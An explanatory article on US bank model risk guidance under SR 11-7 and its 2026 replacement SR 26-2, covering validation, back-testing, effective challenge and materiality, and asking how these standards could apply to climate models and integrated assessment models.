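# Bank model risk management under SR 11-7 and the validation of climate models

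## Bank models, climate models and what validating them means

Banks use quantitative models to decide who gets a loan, what a bond is worth and how much capital to hold against losses. Model risk management aims to keep those models from doing harm by testing them before use, monitoring them afterwards, and giving people who did not build them the authority to object. In the United States, the standard text from 2011 to 2026 was SR 11-7, guidance that the Federal Reserve issued jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the regulator of national banks. A shorter text, SR 26-2, replaced it on 17 April 2026.

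Climate models came into use in finance over the same years. Central banks began to publish climate scenarios, supervisors asked banks to estimate how such scenarios would affect their loans, and governments used related models to put a price on a tonne of carbon dioxide. Some critics argue that these models would fail the checks that banks run on their own models. Judging that claim requires some terms from both fields.

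### What a bank model does

The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defined a model as a quantitative method that applies theory and assumptions to turn input data into estimates. Some inputs may be expert opinion, as long as the output is a number.

Take a credit score. A lender collects records of past borrowers (income, debts, missed payments), notes which of them defaulted, and fits an equation to the data. A common choice is logistic regression, which multiplies each characteristic by a weight, adds up the results to get a score z, and converts the score into a probability of default:

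p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A score of −3 gives a default probability of about 4.7%. If the loan is $10,000 and the bank would lose 60% of it in a default, the expected loss is 0.047 × 0.6 × $10,000, or about $280.

A trading desk needs a different number, value-at-risk (VaR), which is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only on a stated small share of days, such as 1%. One way to estimate it is to reprice today's holdings under the market moves of each of the last 500 trading days, sort the 500 results and take the fifth-worst. If that loss is $10 million, the bank should expect to lose more than $10 million on two or three of the roughly 250 trading days in a year.

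The standard for a good model depends on its use. The Federal Reserve and OCC point out that accuracy matters for a model that forecasts values, while a model that ranks risks needs to distinguish good risks from bad ones. A credit score that doubles every borrower's true probability of default still ranks the borrowers correctly, so a bank could use it to choose between applicants, but reserves based on it would be far too large.

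Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on model output that is wrong or misused. Wrong output comes from bad data, bad theory or coding errors. Misuse is easier to overlook because the model itself may be sound. For example, a score fitted to credit-card customers is of little use for assessing farm mortgages. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the cover letter to the guidance, lists four factors that increase model risk: complexity, uncertainty about inputs and assumptions, breadth of use, and the size of the possible impact. Climate modelling for financial purposes ranks high on all four, which is a reason to take the comparison with banking seriously before deciding how far it goes.

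### From emissions to loan losses

Estimating how a power station's emissions affect mortgage defaults requires several models, each using the output of the one before it as input.

| Link | What comes out | What it mainly rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions scenario | Greenhouse gas emissions, often to 2100 | Economic judgement about growth, technology and policy |
| Climate model | Warming, rainfall, sea level | Physics, with some approximations fitted to observations |
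| Damage function | Lost economic output | Statistics on past weather and output, plus economic judgement about larger warming |
| Macroeconomic model | Unemployment, interest rates, property prices | Economic theory and statistics |
| Bank's credit model | Defaults and loan losses | Statistics on past lending |

A climate model is a computer simulation of the atmosphere, ocean, land and ice, built mainly on physical laws such as the conservation of energy. Clouds are smaller than the cells of the model's grid, so modellers represent them with simplified formulas. They then tune the model by adjusting the uncertain parameters in those formulas until the results match chosen observations. Full climate models are too slow to run for thousands of emissions scenarios, so the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, estimates the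 resulting warming with emulators, which are much simpler models that reproduce the full models' overall behaviour.

The damage function, the equation that converts warming or other climate change into economic loss, rests on much weaker evidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one economist sets the loss at 0.3% of output times the square of the warming in degrees Celsius, and another uses the cube. At 1.4°C, roughly the warming so far, the two equations differ by about a quarter of one percent of output, which would be very hard to distinguish from ordinary economic fluctuations. At 4°C, the square gives a loss of 4.8% and the cube 19.2%.

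Because evidence is scarce, economists compare hot countries with cold ones, or hot years with cool ones in the same place. Other differences between countries, such as Norway and Nigeria, make it hard to isolate the effect of temperature, while comparing years assumes that people will respond to lasting warming much as they respond to one hot summer. The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS) is a group of central banks and supervisors that publishes climate scenarios. Its *Climate macroeconomic modelling handbook* (2024) calls the specification of damage functions the dominant source of uncertainty in modelling the physical impacts of climate change. The handbook adds that most damage functions take temperature as their only input, so they leave out the separate effects of rainfall, sea level and extreme weather and underestimate the damage.

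The last model in the chain is a bank's ordinary lending model. In 2023 the Federal Reserve ran a trial exercise in which six large banks estimated the effect of climate scenarios on their loans. According to the Federal Reserve's *Pilot CSA Exercise Insights* (CSA stands for climate scenario analysis), most of the banks adjusted the inputs to their existing credit models without changing the models themselves. Some acknowledged that this approach assumes old relationships, such as the one between unemployment and default, will hold in a changed climate and economy.

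Some loss estimates skip parts of the chain. For hurricanes, some of the banks used catastrophe models, which simulate thousands of possible storms and estimate the damage to individual properties without an equation about national output. A carbon tax can push a coal company into default whatever the weather does, so that calculation may hardly involve a climate model. It therefore matters which models produced a given loss estimate, because a fault in a damage function is not evidence against a storm simulation, and the physics of the greenhouse effect does not support a guess about the coal company's balance sheet.

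### Two families of integrated assessment model

Integrated assessment models (IAMs) combine the economy, emissions, the climate and, in some versions, climate damages in one program. Weyant (2014) counted about twenty of them in *Integrated assessment of climate change*. They fall into two families with different purposes, and an objection to one family may not apply to the other.

Cost-benefit IAMs are small. The best known are FUND, PAGE and DICE, which the Yale economist William Nordhaus developed. In these models, economic activity produces emissions, emissions cause warming, and warming reduces economic output through a damage function. The model searches for the path of emissions cuts at which the cost of cutting one more tonne equals the damage that the cut would avoid, with future damage discounted to present value. The same equations yield the social cost of carbon, the damage from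 one additional tonne of carbon dioxide.

Process-based IAMs are large models that represent power plants, fuels, transport, farming and forests in detail. Users typically set a climate target first, often a limit on total emissions, and the model calculates the cheapest way to meet it. The IPCC notes that, with few exceptions, these models do not feed climate damage back into the economy. They can therefore run without a damage function, the most criticized part of the chain. The NGFS has built its scenarios on three IAMs since 2020 and, according to its handbook, runs them from a preset climate target in the same way.

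The families are not independent. Weyant explains that builders of small cost-benefit models often set their equation for the cost of cutting emissions to match results from the detailed models, so an error in the detailed models about the price of solar power, for example, could carry over into the small ones. Weyant divides the families slightly differently from the IPCC, since some of the detailed models Weyant describes project impacts such as lost crops or flooded land.

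These models are both hard to test against events because their main output is the best policy, or the cheapest one, under stated assumptions. If governments do something else, nothing that happens afterwards will show whether the recommended path was the right one. Modelers can still test the parts by comparing the temperature equations with larger climate models, and the assumed price of solar panels with what panels later cost.

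### Forecasts, projections, hindcasts and back-tests

A forecast is a statement of what will happen. In January, a lender might forecast that 2% of its card customers will default by December, and in December it can count the defaults. Climate scientists make forecasts too, usually for a season or a few years ahead. The IPCC reserves the term "climate prediction" for these estimates of how the climate will actually evolve from a particular starting state.

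A projection is a model result that is conditional on an assumed scenario, such as "If emissions halve by 2040, the world in 2060 will be 1.8°C warmer than before industrialisation." If emissions rise instead and the warming in 2060 is 2.4°C, the difference does not count against the climate model, because the assumed emissions never occurred. A fair test would rerun the model with the real emissions and compare the result with 2.4°C.

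A hindcast is a model run over a past period, which modellers then compare with observations from that period. A modeller might start a simulation in 1900, supply the greenhouse gases and volcanic eruptions of the next 120 years, and check whether the simulated temperatures match the thermometer record.

A back-test also compares a model's forecasts with past outcomes, but those outcomes must come from a period that the developers did not use to build the model, and the comparison must match the model's forecast horizon. If a bank builds its 1% VaR model on data up to the end of 2024 and checks it against 2025, it should expect two or three days with losses above the estimate. If it finds nine, the model is almost certainly too optimistic, because a correct model would produce nine or more such days in only about one year in a thousand, provided that bad days do not cluster.

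A hindcast can fall short of a back-test because modellers may have looked at the historical record while tuning the model, which makes agreement with that record weaker evidence than agreement with data nobody had seen. Climate projections also have far fewer outcomes to be tested against. A one-day VaR model can be compared with 250 new outcomes a year, while a temperature record of about 150 years contains only three separate periods as long as a fifty-year projection. Checking day by day adds little, because the climate system is chaotic and tiny differences at the start soon produce different weather. A model may still get the statistics of weather right, but those are customarily averaged over thirty years. Climate scientists make up part of the shortfall by checking many things at once, such as regional patterns, the seasons and the cooling after a large volcanic eruption.

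### Verification and validation

People who build simulations distinguish verification from validation. Verification establishes whether the code computes what its developers intended. Validation establishes whether the model performs as expected for its intended use, and where its limits lie.

Verification should catch a programmer's mistake such as entering an interest rate of 5% as 5 instead of 0.05. It will not detect a problem if the code is perfect but every borrower in the data took out a loan during a boom, and the model will still underestimate defaults in a recession. Climate models can go wrong in the same two ways. A team may confirm that no coding error lets energy leak out of its simulated atmosphere, but the model may still produce too little cloud over the Southern Ocean.

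Bank supervisors treat checking a model's code as one part of validating the model. The Federal Reserve's 2011 letter describes validation as work "intended to verify that models are performing as expected" and extends it to inputs, calculations, outputs and reports. Validation also includes assessing conceptual soundness, which is the quality of a model's theory, design, assumptions and data, and of the evidence for them. Another part, outcomes analysis, compares outputs with what actually happened, and back-testing is one form of it. Ongoing monitoring repeats the checks once the model is in use, and benchmarking compares a model's inputs and outputs with those of alternative models or data. The guiding principle throughout is effective challenge, which is critical analysis by competent, objective people with enough influence to get a model changed.

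Models are validated for an intended use, so no model is valid in general. A climate model that gives a useful estimate of global temperature in 2050 may be worthless for estimating flood risk on one street in Miami. The claim that climate models would fail validation is therefore incomplete without a specific model and decision.

### Whom the guidance addresses

US guidance on model risk applies to banks. The 2011 text covered the institutions that the Federal Reserve and the OCC supervise, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017 for the banks it supervises. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) also applies to banking organisations, chiefly those with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that the new guidance sets no enforceable standards.

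Model risk guidance is relevant to a climate model only when a bank uses the model or its output. The 2026 guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, applies the same principles to products from outside suppliers, including complete models, data and single parameter values. Its definition of a model covers methods that apply "statistical, economic, or financial theories" and omits the word "mathematical", which was in the 2011 version. A simulation of the atmosphere may therefore fall outside the new definition when taken alone, but a loan-loss model that uses its results falls within it.

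In that situation, the bank has to satisfy itself about the model. The research centre that built it has no duty under the guidance, and neither does a government department that calculates a social cost of carbon. US regulators once had separate principles on climate risk for large banks but withdrew them in October 2025. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce withdrawal of principles for climate-related financial risk management* (2025) gives as the reason that existing standards already require banks to manage their risks effectively.

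So a climate research centre cannot breach SR 11-7, and could not have done so while the letter was in force. The argument for holding its models to something like a bank's standards has to rest on the decisions people make with them, some of which are far larger than any bank's. Which of the letter's principles could transfer to climate models and IAMs, whatever the law requires?

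## SR 11-7: what the 2011 guidance asked of banks

SR 11-7 was a five-page letter with 21 pages of guidance attached. It applied from 4 April 2011 until the Federal Reserve replaced it with SR 26-2 in April 2026. The guidance set out what banks "should" do. *Model Risk Management at U.S. Operations of Foreign Banking Organizations* (Palmer, Jennings and Meadow, 2013), a briefing for those banks, described the guidance as supervisory expectations.

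How much a bank had to do depended on how much harm its models could cause. A community bank with a few simple models could do far less than a bank that ran its trading, lending and capital planning on hundreds of them. When the FDIC adopted nearly the same text, it did not expect the guidance to apply to banks with less than $1 billion in assets, unless their use of models was significant, complex or unusually risky.

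The details of SR 11-7 matter because anyone who says a climate model would have failed under the guidance has to name the requirement the model would have failed.

### Where the guidance came from

In 1996 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where national supervisors agree on common capital rules, first let banks use their own models to calculate how much capital to hold against trading losses. Brown, McGourty and Schuermann (2015) point out in *Model Risk and the Great Financial Crisis* that the term "model risk" does not appear in the document that allowed this.

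Four years later, the OCC's *Risk Modeling* (2000), a bulletin usually called OCC 2000-16, set out three checks: an independent review of a model's logic, a comparison with other models, and a comparison of the model's predictions with later events. The OCC had seen banks damage their profits and reputations by relying on wrong prices or reading too much into a model's results. It wrote that in many more cases only luck had prevented large losses. In 2005 the FDIC still called the bulletin the primary source of formal guidance on model governance.

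When the financial crisis came, large banks had been using "economic capital" models since the 1990s to estimate how much capital they needed to survive almost any year. They typically aimed for a one-year chance of default of about 0.05%, or one in 2,000. Brown and colleagues, consultants who build and validate such models, compare the published estimates of 16 institutions with their worst one-year losses in the crisis. At four of the 16, losses were at least 1.5 times the estimate. The same crisis hit all 16, so they are not independent tests, but errors of that size are hard to attribute to bad luck. Supervisors had never put the models through a standard formal review, because banks used them for internal assessments.

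The OCC's *Sound Practices for Model Risk Management* (2011), the bulletin that announced the new guidance and rescinded OCC 2000-16, attributes the changes to a decade of supervisory experience and does not mention the crisis. Validation remained central, but the agencies added expectations for how banks develop, use and govern models because they reasoned that weak governance would undermine even good validation.

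### Error and misuse

The Federal Reserve and the OCC divided a model into three components: inputs, the processing that turns them into estimates, and the reports that present the estimates to managers. Banks had to validate all three, because even a correct estimate could mislead if it was reported poorly. The OCC had warned in 2000 that decision makers often mistook a risk estimate for the worst case. A 1% VaR of $10 million, for example, does not show how much the bank will lose on the two or three days a year when losses exceed that amount.

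The definition of a model excluded plain arithmetic. In a 2021 handbook, the OCC told its examiners that a spreadsheet that adds up figures, or applies fixed rules with no uncertainty in the result, is a tool and generally needs lighter controls than a model. A model's estimates are uncertain because they involve assumptions and hypotheses.

Errors could occur at any stage of a model's development, from design to programming. The agencies counted shortcuts among these errors, because an approximation that makes a hard problem manageable may also make the model less accurate than the bank needs.

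A bank could misuse a model deliberately, for example by applying it to a new product, or gradually and unintentionally, as customers and markets changed. Brown and colleagues quote Emanuel Derman of Goldman Sachs, who wrote in the 1990s that "inevitably, a model will be used in ways its creator never intended". Derman thought the only practical defence was to have informed and patient users who understood what could go wrong.

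Banks also had to consider the risk from their models together. If the models for mortgages, company loans and bonds all use the same unemployment forecast, an error in that forecast makes all three wrong at once, and validating each model separately may miss it.

### Effective challenge

Banks heard informed criticism of their models before the crisis. Many used a formula called the Gaussian copula to estimate how likely the loans in a pool were to default together, and from that to value securities backed by the pool. The formula treated the correlation between loans as a constant. According to a magazine account that Brown and colleagues quote, investment banks regularly phoned Darrell Duffie of Stanford to ask about it, and he warned them each time that it was unsuitable for valuation or risk management. The industry kept using it. In May 2005, after a downgrade of General Motors, traders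 who had hedged according to the formula found that their hedges slightly increased their losses.

Duffie knew enough to criticise the formula but had no power to stop a bank from using it. The agencies meant their principle of effective challenge to address this problem. It depended on a combination of incentives, competence and influence.

The guidance relied first on separation to give validators an incentive to criticize a model. They should generally have had no part in building or using it, and no stake in whether it was found valid. Banks could strengthen this incentive by tying validators' pay and performance reviews to the quality of their criticism. The agencies valued complaints from the business managers who used a model, but did not want banks to depend on them, because users tend to question only the results that hurt them. A trading desk that would protest if a model overstated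 its risk may keep quiet if the model understates it.

Competent validators needed both technical skill and familiarity with the business. A statistician who does not know how a bank forecloses on a house, for example, may not notice that a mortgage model leaves out the legal costs. Validators could learn from a model's developer but could not rely on the developer as an objective or sole source of information.

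The guidance asked that validators have enough influence for the bank to act on their findings. They needed explicit authority to challenge developers and escalate problems, and a manager senior enough to get those problems fixed. The agencies suggested looking for a record of models that the bank had changed because of validation. In an informal survey of about two dozen large banks, Brown and colleagues found that about half of the heads of model risk management reported directly to the chief risk officer, which put them at the same level as the heads of credit and market risk.

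The agencies wanted validation to be independent because that helped to get the incentives right, but they wrote that independence "is not an end in itself". The test was what validators did and what resulted, so a bank with a separate validation department could still fall short if the department never got a model changed. Developers and users could do some of the validation, as long as an independent party reviewed their work critically and added tests of its own.

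The OCC had been more lenient in 2000, when it asked for independence "to the extent feasible" because small banks had few people to choose from. Large banks had a different problem. The OCC told its examiners in 2021 that developers and validators usually have very similar skills and so tend to consult each other informally, which can erode the validators' independence however the bank is organised.

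Academic peer review only partly meets these conditions. Reviewers usually know the subject and did not build the model, but their influence ends at publication, so they cannot stop a bank or a finance ministry from using the result.

### Owners, control staff and auditors

Every model needed an owner, normally in the business unit that used it, who answered for its use and performance. The owner made sure the model had been validated and approved, and told control staff about new or changed models. Control staff managed the validation and could restrict a model's use. They could also allow a model to be used temporarily before validation was complete, but only under further controls, such as a deadline for finishing the validation and limits on use until then.

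Under SR 11-7, the board of directors had ultimate responsibility for managing model risk. Directors or their delegates approved the bank's model risk policies and reviewed them every year. Senior managers handled model risk day to day and reported significant risks to the board, including risks that several models shared.

The agencies asked each bank to keep a firm-wide inventory of models in use, in development and recently retired. Each entry was to give the model's purpose, actual use, any restrictions, the source of its inputs (including other models), the people responsible, the dates of past and planned validation, and how long the bank expected the model to remain valid. Banks also had to document each model separately, in enough detail for someone unfamiliar with it to understand how it worked, what it assumed and what its limits were. The agencies acknowledged that developers who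 know a model well may see little point in documenting it, and suggested that banks reward them for doing so.

The guidance asked internal audit to assess the whole model risk management framework without repeating the validation. Suppose validators approved a mortgage model only for fixed-rate loans. An auditor would check that the inventory listed the model and its restriction, that validation happened on time, that loan officers had used the model only for fixed-rate loans, and that the validators had the skill and standing to object. An auditor who had helped to validate models could not take part in assessing the framework. Auditors reported their findings to the board or its delegate.

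Following the guidance was expensive. Brown and colleagues report that by 2015 a large bank commonly had 50 to 150 models for the Federal Reserve's annual stress tests alone, and that each took four to eight weeks to validate. At six weeks each, a single team would need more than eleven years to validate a hundred models. Some banks' model risk groups were approaching the size of the groups that built the models.

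### Building the model

Under SR 11-7, developers had to start with a clear statement of the model's purpose, then document its theory and explain its mathematics, including the weak points. The agencies expected published research and sound industry practice to generally support the theory, and wanted developers to compare it with the alternatives.

Developers also had to show that the data suited the purpose. For example, a bank that started lending in Arizona with no record of defaults there could use data from Nevada, but it had to identify the Nevada figures as a substitute, justify the choice and tell the model's users what might go wrong. Where developers adjusted a model's results by judgement, they had to do so systematically and document the adjustments.

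The guidance asked banks to test models under a wide range of conditions, including some outside ordinary expectations, because a model that gives sensible results for typical inputs can give absurd ones for extreme inputs. For example, a hypothetical model might set the default rate at one percentage point below half the unemployment rate. It would give believable default rates of 1.5% at 5% unemployment and 4% at 10% unemployment, but an impossible −0.25% at 1.5% unemployment. A bank that finds such a limit can state it and restrict the model's use. The guidance also asked banks to test how a model's results would affect any other model that used them as inputs.

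The agencies expected banks to give decision makers clear reports, and recommended ranges of estimates over single numbers where possible, to avoid "spurious precision". Brown and colleagues give the example of a slice of a subprime mortgage security that two rating agencies rated before the crisis. The slice was only 0.7 percentage points wide. Its investors would lose nothing if losses on the pool fell just short of that band, and everything if losses passed through it. A rating for such a slice makes sense only if the model can predict the losses on thousands of mortgages to within a fraction of a percentage point.

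### Checking the theory and monitoring the model

To assess conceptual soundness, validators reviewed the developers' evidence for the design, assumptions and data, and ran further tests where needed. One of the main tools was sensitivity analysis, in which validators changed an input slightly and looked at how much the result changed. They could also change several inputs at once to check for interactions that no single change would reveal.

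Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998, shows what this kind of test can uncover. One of its typical trades was to buy corporate bonds and sell US Treasury bonds short, so that a general fall in bond prices would cost it money on one side and make money on the other. The remaining risk depended on how closely the two moved together. If both sides have the same volatility σ and their correlation is ρ, the volatility of the combined position is

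σ × √(2 × (1 − ρ))

A small drop in the correlation, from 0.96 to 0.90, raises (1 − ρ) from 0.04 to 0.10 and the volatility by almost 60%. LTCM's actual trade was slightly more sensitive. According to an analysis by Philippe Jorion that Brown and colleagues summarise, LTCM assumed a correlation of about 0.96, which implied a monthly volatility of 8.1%. The volatility would have been 13.6% at a correlation of 0.90 and 19.2% at 0.85. The correlation had been as low as 0.75 in 1992. The guidance never covered hedge funds, but a validator following it would have tried other correlations and asked for a longer history of data.

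The guidance asked banks to review each model in use at least once a year and monitor it in between. This included process verification, which meant checking that data were still complete and accurate, that the code was correct, and that nobody could change it without permission and a record. The OCC had explained in 2000 that a modest change in an assumption about future interest-rate volatility can hide a trading loss or a breached risk limit, and that senior managers are unlikely to notice the change. The 2011 text singled out spreadsheets as particularly prone to model risk, a problem JPMorgan encountered the following year.

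Monitoring also included benchmarking, which meant comparing a bank's model with an outside one. If the two disagreed, the bank had to find out why. Disagreement did not prove the bank's model wrong, because the benchmark was only another estimate. The Federal Reserve and the OCC also warned against taking too much comfort from agreement. Two models that share data and assumptions can easily agree and both be wrong, a risk in any field that compares its models mainly with each other.

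Banks also had to track overrides, the cases where staff overruled a model's output. A high rate of overrides, or overrides that consistently improved the results, often meant that the model needed revision. For example, if loan officers approve a fifth of the applicants whose credit scores are too low for approval, and those borrowers repay as reliably as other borrowers, the officers evidently know something that the score leaves out.

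### A back-test with numbers

The last element of validation was outcomes analysis. The method depended on the model's purpose, and the agencies wanted banks to run several tests because each has weaknesses. Their best-known example was back-testing value at risk (VaR), which allows an exact calculation.

Supervisors call a day on which the loss exceeds the VaR an exception. Over 250 trading days, a correct 1% model should produce 250 × 0.01 = 2.5 exceptions on average. If one day's result has no bearing on the next, the chance of exactly k exceptions is

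P(k) = C(250, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250 − k)

where C(250, k) is the number of ways of picking k days out of 250. The chance of no exceptions is 0.99^250, or 8.1%. For one, two, three and four exceptions the formula gives 20.5%, 25.7%, 21.5% and 13.4%. Together these come to 89.2%, which leaves a 10.8% chance of five or more. Carrying the sum on to nine leaves about 0.025% for ten or more, or one year in 4,000.

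The Basel Committee's *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996) used these probabilities to sort results into green, yellow and red zones. The last two columns below show how a model would fare if its VaR were too low and losses exceeded it on 2% or 3% of days.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Correct model (1%) | Too low (2%) | Too low (3%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
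| 5 to 9 | Yellow | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% |
| 10 or more | Red | 0.03% | 3.0% | 22.1% |

A model that produces twice as many exceptions as it should would still fall in the green zone in 44 years out of 100. The underlying errors are sizeable. If daily profits and losses follow a normal distribution, a bank that should report a VaR of $10 million but reports only $8.1 million will see exceptions on about 3% of days. The Committee chose three zones because no single cut-off would pass nearly all accurate models and reject nearly all inaccurate ones.

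A bank's capital requirement rose with the number of exceptions. The rules set the requirement by multiplying the bank's VaR by at least three. Five exceptions generally added 0.40 to the multiplier and nine added 0.85, unless the bank could show that its model was sound. Ten added 1.00 almost automatically, and the bank had to start improving the model at once. A VaR of $10 million would require $30 million of capital in the green zone and $40 million in the red. The Committee strongly favoured sparing correct models, since it put even nine exceptions in the yellow zone. The current Basel rules, published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), keep the three zones but call the middle one amber.

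VaR assumes that a bank's positions stay unchanged, while actual profits include fees and the results of trades made during the day. To make the test fairer, the Basel Committee urged banks to compare VaR with both their actual profit or loss and what it would have been with positions unchanged. Rerunning a climate model with the emissions that actually occurred similarly helps separate errors in the model from errors in the assumed emissions.

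The Committee also used one-day losses for the back-test, although the capital requirement was based on possible losses over ten days. Trading desks change their positions so much in ten days that a comparison over that period would have meant little.

In 2011 the agencies asked banks to check whether exceptions clustered, because a count alone does not distinguish five in one week from five spread over a year. A cluster suggests that the model adapts too slowly when markets turn, and it violates the assumption of independence behind the formula above. Banks were also to check other points on the loss distribution, such as the loss they should exceed on 5% of days. A good fit to past data did not count as a back-test, even if developers had set those data aside while building the model.

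### Models that banks could not fully test

A daily VaR model produces 250 results a year, and the bank can inspect every line of its code. For many other models, banks had far fewer results or less access to the code.

The Federal Reserve and the OCC applied the same principles to models from outside suppliers, but adjusted the method because a supplier may keep its code secret. The bank had to get evidence from the supplier showing how it had built and tested the model, and a clear account of the model's limitations. If the bank could not see inside the model, it had to rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking. It had to validate its own use of the model, justify any settings it had changed, and compare the results with its own losses. It also had to keep as much knowledge in-house as it could, in case the supplier went out of business.

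Banks had to do this work even for models with a good reputation. The OCC had reported in 2000 that banks often found material errors when they checked commercial models, and it rejected the argument that such models needed no checking because they had "met the market test". A bank could, however, use validation done by others. Palmer and colleagues told foreign banks that a validation from the home country might be acceptable, provided that it applied to the American business and met the standards of SR 11-7. Similarly, a bank that took a warming path or a damage estimate from the NGFS could have drawn on other people's tests, but would have had to show that they were relevant to its own loans.

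SR 11-7 said that models with "long forecast horizons should be back-tested", even though the necessary data would take years to accumulate. In the meantime, it asked banks to add tests over shorter periods, including "early warning" measures that began very soon after they introduced a model.

Suppose a model predicts that 6% of a group of mortgages will default within ten years, and that 0.5% of the borrowers will have missed three payments by the end of the first year. If the first-year figure is actually 1.5%, the bank has reason to distrust the ten-year forecast nine years before it can check the final default rate. If the figure is 0.5%, the bank has learned less, because the model may still be wrong about how a recession in year seven would affect defaults. The agencies therefore treated early measures as complements to the full back-test, which the bank still had to carry out. For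 a fifty-year climate projection, the first ten or twenty years of warming would be a similar early measure.

Banks were also expected to check forecasts that depended on a scenario against outcomes. The OCC had noted in 2000 that many bank models, especially those that project a bank's assets and liabilities, give results that depend on how the economy develops, and that banks could validate these models against actual outcomes over time. For example, a model might project how many depositors will leave if interest rates rise by two points. If rates then rise by that much, the bank can compare the projection with the number who left.

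The agencies allowed a bank to use a model even when the data for a necessary test did not exist, if the bank documented what it had been unable to test, told users and senior managers, and offset the uncertainty with compensating controls. The Federal Reserve's covering letter listed some of these controls, such as adjusting the output, restricting the model's use, or relying on other models or approaches. The agencies were particularly concerned with new models and with existing models in new applications. Running a bank's ordinary credit model on a climate scenario can fairly be called a new application.

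SR 11-7 treated a failed test more seriously than a test the bank could not run. If validators found significant deficiencies, the bank was to stop using the model, or use it only under very tight constraints, until it had resolved them. If the deficiencies were too severe to fix within the model's framework, the bank was to reject the model.

Under SR 11-7, a bank could not have rejected a climate projection merely because its target year was decades away. A critic would have had a much stronger case against a bank that relied on such a projection without telling its managers how little of it had been tested, or against a model with known faults that nobody could repair. The guidance left much else to judgement. The agencies set no general limit on error and did not define how scarce data had to be before a test became infeasible. Banks set their own thresholds in advance, so one careful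 bank could have used a thirty-year model within limits while another rejected the same model.

### Why caution was not enough

The simplest compensating control is to make the estimate more severe. A bank unsure of its loss forecast can raise it, or hold extra capital in case the model is wrong. The Federal Reserve and the OCC considered this generally prudent, but said it was "not an excuse to avoid improving models" and gave several reasons to distrust it.

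A severe-looking number taken from a faulty model may not be severe. For example, a bank's model might describe daily losses as a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $4 million. To be safe, the bank prepares for a loss that would be exceeded on only one day in a thousand under the model, which is 3.09 standard deviations, or about $12.4 million. If the true standard deviation is $8 million, losses will exceed that amount on about one day in sixteen, so the bank's caution gives it little protection.

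An assumption that is cautious for one bank can also be reckless for another. A sharp rise in interest rates is a severe scenario for a bank that holds long-term fixed-rate bonds, but it may raise the income of a bank that lends at floating rates. An assumption can stop being cautious as conditions change. A bank that allowed for a 10% fall in house prices might have been prudent after years of stability, but badly exposed a few years later, when prices had doubled.

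For these reasons, a bank that called its estimate conservative had to define what it meant by that, measure how conservative the estimate was, and tell the model's users. Sensitivity analysis could sometimes show that an estimate was conservative. The agencies also worried that developers might see a margin of safety as a reason not to improve a poor model, and that users might stop believing the results. For example, a lending manager who thinks a model always doubles the likely loss will learn to halve its estimates, even in a year when the higher figure is right.

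## SR 26-2: the 2026 replacement and what it changed

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced SR 11-7 with new joint guidance, known as SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC. It is about 12 pages long, down from 21. The agencies kept effective challenge and the three elements of validation, but removed most of the detail about how a bank should carry them out. The new guidance mostly describes what "sound practice" involves instead of telling banks what they "should" do, as the 2011 text did.

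The agencies also withdrew several documents related to SR 11-7. A law firm's summary, Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), gives the full list:

- the 2011 guidance in all three agencies' versions (SR 11-7, OCC Bulletin 2011-12 and the FDIC's FIL-22-2017)
- a 2021 joint statement on the models that banks use to detect money laundering (SR 21-8, OCC Bulletin 2021-19 and FIL-27-2021)
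- OCC Bulletin 1997-24, on examining credit scoring models
- the "Model Risk Management" booklet of the Comptroller's Handbook, the OCC's manual for its examiners

In the booklet, the OCC explained how to tell a model from a tool and warned that validators and developers tend to consult each other informally. The new guidance covers the distinction between models and tools in its definition of a model, but it does not address informal consultation.

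### Size and materiality

The Federal Reserve and the OCC set no size threshold in 2011, and the FDIC later set one at $1 billion in assets. All three agencies now expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC supervises banks below that same size as community banks, according to *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a comparison of the two texts by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell.

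The guidance can also apply to banks below the size threshold if they have complex models or unusual activities. A $25 billion bank that mainly makes local home loans would normally fall outside the guidance, but one with a large derivatives business might be covered.

For banks within its scope, the guidance is organised around materiality, which has two parts, exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's decisions, and a bank can measure it, for example, by the size of the loan portfolio the model affects. Purpose requires judgement. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies generally see more risk in a model that helps a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks than in one that does neither. They treat a model's inherent risk, which comes from its complexity, assumptions and data, as separate from materiality.

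Suppose a bank's economists estimate how much warming will reduce property values by 2050. If they use the estimate only in a discussion paper, the bank could reasonably call the model immaterial. The bank would then need to do little more than identify the model, monitor its performance and watch for any change in use that might make it material. If the bank used the same estimate to set reserves against $20 billion of coastal mortgages, the model's inherent risk would be the same, but the model would be material and would warrant rigorous oversight.

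The 2011 guidance also called materiality important but gave banks no method for assessing it. The new method lets a bank focus its validators' time where an error would cost the most. But it relies heavily on the bank's own classification, so a very uncertain model can escape close scrutiny if the bank underestimates how much its managers rely on it.

### What changed in validation

SR 11-7 called for a review of every model "at least annually", and SR 26-2 sets no interval. This change is smaller than it appears, because the annual review was a check on whether the model was working and whether the existing validation was still sufficient, and it could simply confirm earlier work. In 2025 the OCC had already told community banks that the guidance did not require them to validate models every year. SR 11-7 described full revalidation "at some fixed interval" only as good practice, and the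 agencies have dropped that recommendation too.

Banks now decide when to review a model based on its purpose, its method, how often it changes and what data are available. This makes sense for a model whose evidence changes slowly, since a yearly review might find nothing new. But a fixed date makes someone ask whether the research behind a model is still valid, even when the model's users see no reason to.

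SR 26-2 mentions "an urgent business need" as a possible reason to use a model before validation is complete. SR 11-7 already allowed such use if banks warned the people concerned and put controls on the model's use. The new text keeps both conditions but leaves out the suggested deadline for finishing the validation.

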